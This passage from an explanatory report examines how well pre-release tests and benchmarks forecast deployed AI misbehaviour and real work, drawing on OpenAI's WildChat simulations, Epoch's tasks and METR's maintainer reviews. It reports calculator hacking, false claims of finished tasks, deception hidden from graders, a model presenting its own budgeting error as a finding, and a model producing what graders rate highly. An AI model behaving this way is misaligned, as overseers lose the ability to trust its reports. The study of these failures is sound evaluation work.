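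The correlation between WildChat rates and actual rates was 0.65, which, like the 0.91, pools very different kinds of misbehaviour. 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, though Sheahan and Carroll call them surprisingly accurate. If the forecast from WildChat is 10 violations per 100,000 replies, the actual number could plausibly be as low as 1 or as high as 110. Such forecasts are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to enforce a maximum failure rate.

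The average rank correlation of 0.57 between models within a category is better evidence about differences between models, because the contrast between common and rare failures can't inflate it. In a similar analysis by Carroll and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

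Testing a model on old conversations can still reveal new kinds of failure. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and it did so on WildChat, a public dataset of older chatbot conversations, at about the same rate as in real use. Outsiders' estimates are also only a little less accurate when they can't read a model's private reasoning. The average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

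Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. This figure must be on a different scale from the average of 3.6, which covers the same six categories and two more, so the true size of the gap is unclear. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger under a second scoring method. These results are for ChatGPT, where agentic use is much less common than in a coding product, and the forecasts could be even worse for a real agent.

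### Rare failures

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, but the failure would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is a single retrospective result, that an audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

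Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to forecast behaviours that may be too rare to appear in testing. A model's replies vary, so a request that gets a safe reply today might get a dangerous one on another attempt. They therefore estimate the probability that each test request will produce a given behaviour, and find that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows. They extend that trend to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested, so 10,000 tests could help forecast risks across ten million uses.

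Carroll and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as an evaluator reweights a test with too many tool requests. Neither approach would help much with failures that appear only when a model has an ability or tool that was never used in the old conversations.

### Missing users and imperfect graders

The main study excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, the API that businesses build on, conversations with attached files, and users who don't share their data. The hospital described at the start uses its own software, so none of the ChatGPT forecasts cover it.

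A hospital with a year of its own conversations could still use this method by replaying them through a new model, with simulated tools, before switching to it. This would be a form of local validation that needs no new patients.

The simulation also covers only the next reply, so it can miss problems that build up over a conversation. But in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

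Another weakness is that the same OpenAI model grades both the simulated and the real replies. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies are violations and the grader misses half of them. The forecast and the rate measured after release will both be 50 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict the rate of violations its grader will later detect. The team reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but some forms of deception are visible only in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. If that trend continues, forecasts and later measurements could agree closely while both miss the same deception.

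### Other developers

No other developer appears to have published forecasts of failure rates and then checked them against real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest. It counts how often the model mentions being tested, both in safety tests and in deployment, and treats a high rate in a test as a sign that the test's results may not hold in deployment. This can identify a suspect test, but it doesn't measure how far the test's failure rate is from the rate in deployment.

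Evidence from outside the AI laboratories is mostly about failures that occurred despite benchmark testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Even a very good model can be expected to give some unsafe responses at that volume. Without a forecast to compare them with, these responses don't show whether the benchmark was misleading or users expected too much of a high score.

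## Whether capability scores predict useful work

Before a company buys an AI model, benchmark scores are often its main evidence of how useful the model will be. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, combines many benchmark results into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on tasks from Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65% of the standard for an employee, 17 points below Fable.

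A gap between scores and work can have three explanations, and each calls for a different response from the buyer:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's standard is stricter than the test's | Every model does worse at work, but the order holds | Trust the ranking and discount the rates |
| The test measures something else | The order changes, even between models with very different scores | Try the models on the employer's own tasks |
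| The models are too similar | The order changes only between models with close scores | Treat close scores as a tie |

### The tasks at Epoch

Epoch ran an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

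Epoch scored each model by the share of items its work met on a rubric, which listed what Epoch would require of an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In November, Epoch again graded six models by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

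A score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that any of the October outputs would have been rejected or sent back if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone at Epoch would have to catch that mistake before using the rest of the report.

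Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 65%, the model will meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 82%, Fable 5.2's average, it will meet all ten in 14% of attempts, and at 95%, in 60%. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would make complete successes more common than this. Still, a model can improve steadily on a rubric for a long time while producing almost nothing that an employer can use unchanged, and then become useful quite quickly.

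An all-or-nothing standard can produce very low scores. In an early test by Scale AI on whole freelance projects, the best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% included incomplete or malformed files. Because all the scores were so low, the test was of little use for choosing between models.

Epoch's average leaves out some successes. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will increasingly understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

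### What a tied score leaves open

Even if the index predicts work well, two models with the same index score can differ a lot at work. Let r be the correlation between index scores and work scores, and s the standard deviation of the work scores. Under the usual assumptions of linear regression, the standard deviation of the gap between two tied models is

s × √[2(1 − r²)]

If r is 0.79, the average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data, and s is 20 points, this comes to 17 points. The gap between Fable and Astra would then be ordinary, which makes it weak evidence against the index. It is still a good reason not to use index scores to choose between tied models.

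The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. Suppose Fable's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, as in October, the 95% interval for an average lead of 17 points would run from about zero to 34.

How models rank also seems to depend on the kind of work. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first, ahead of Fable 5.2, although Astra is weak at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks, Fable 5.2 ranks ahead of Astra. GDPx's designers chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to earn the highest returns, and left out fields such as government and insurance (*GDPx*; Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). The best model scored only 12% at launch,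 so a small number of tasks may determine the order of the top models.

A single index can hide differences between domains by averaging them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and sets a record of 170 in mathematics, but trails by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks. A software company choosing by the overall index would pick the model with the lower software score.

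Benchmarks may also fail to measure some skills that office work requires. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's reading of mostly negative user feedback, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with". If Mowshowitz is right, benchmarks with clear instructions and automatic grading would overrate Astra for open-ended office work. In line with this, the models in Epoch's October round did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

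### From passing tests to acceptance by maintainers

In software, researchers can compare benchmark results with a decision that people make in ordinary work. The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, judges changes with automated tests instead. Epoch AI describes it as 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects and says it mainly measures whether models can fix simple bugs.

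For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from runs by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

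METR used that 68% to adjust for inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The average gap between the share of changes that passed the tests and the share maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of changes passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

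The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 human changes. Given sampling error alone, the human acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%, and the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, since their projects had already merged them. That would have made the human rate too high and the adjusted AI scores too low, but neither problem is nearly large enough to eliminate the gap.

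Much of the gap exists because maintainers apply a stricter standard than the tests do. They rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. But other changes broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported bug, and the tests missed these faults even though they were supposed to catch them.

The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. A company that sends a model's first draft back with comments might see a much smaller gap than one that expects to merge the draft unchanged.

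The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. On the conditional view, the project could be a moderator. But METR had only one reviewer from pytest, so it can't tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

### Whether the order of the coding models holds

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

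| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.46. With five models, that could easily be chance, and METR warns that these estimates extrapolate beyond the range of task lengths in the data. But METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which probably explains its fall from second place to joint last. If that holds more widely, the tests don't measure a skill on which models differ, and a buyer can't correct for it by discounting every score equally. Going by the rounded figures, the tests overstate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon by a factor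 of about 2 and GPT-5's by about 20.

The horizons shrink so much because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's odds of success drop by a third each time task length doubles. If a stricter standard cuts its success rate on 50-minute tasks from 50% to 26%, its horizon falls from 50 minutes to about 8. A moderate drop in success rate can therefore correspond to a very large drop in time horizon.

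All five models are old by current standards, and so is the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a model's score could be too high or too low. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems they checked, but with so few problems the true share could be as high as 19%.

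Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, are designed to grade code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. A software company could treat that score as a rough estimate of how often it would accept the model's changes only if the benchmark's grades match its reviewers' decisions and the benchmark's projects resemble its own.

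A model can write code that maintainers accept and still not be useful to developers. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, when the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Today's models are far stronger, so that result is weak evidence of their effect. It does show that time saved is a separate criterion, which neither the tests nor the maintainers' decisions measure.

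### Jobs that benchmarks don't cover

For most occupations, a buyer can't find a benchmark based on the work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts public benchmarks that test agents and that the leading models haven't saturated. By this vendor's count, 29 such benchmarks cover 208 of 923 US occupations and 924 of 18,797 work tasks (about 5%). They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

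One way to fill the gaps is to have AI write the tests. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) uses language models to generate exams on work tasks, because benchmarks of real work are expensive to build and update. Cheaper exams could cover many more jobs, but an accounting exam does not necessarily predict how well a model does accounting work any better than a general benchmark does.

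General scores did predict results on Zhu's tests that imitate paid work. But those tests have prepared instructions and a fixed grading method, so they may share the weaknesses that Epoch's tasks and METR's reviewers exposed.

### Progress over time

Scores are a better guide to improvement over long periods than to differences between rival models. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon rose on both measures, but much more by the automated tests (from 4 to 50 minutes) than by maintainers' decisions (from 2 to 8 minutes).

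It is less certain whether useful ability improves more slowly than scores. METR estimates that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that held the record when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Those data are consistent with useful ability improving more slowly than scores, at the same pace, or faster.

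From one release to the next, test passes and maintainer acceptance can improve by different amounts. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then added only three passes, but its code quality was clearly better. A company that upgraded according to SWE-bench scores would have expected most of the benefit from Opus 4, when more of it came from Sonnet 4.5.

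Epoch's work shows a similar pattern. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his own job with AI agents, and they failed every task. By October, Epoch had partly automated its basic charts. Fable's index score then rose from 166 for version 5.1 to 174 for version 5.2, a record according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82%. OpenAI's model also gained on the index, from 169 to roughly Fable's level, but averaged 65% on the tasks in both rounds. Changes in the tasks or grading between rounds could explain part of this difference, and Epoch could check by giving all four models the same tasks and graders.
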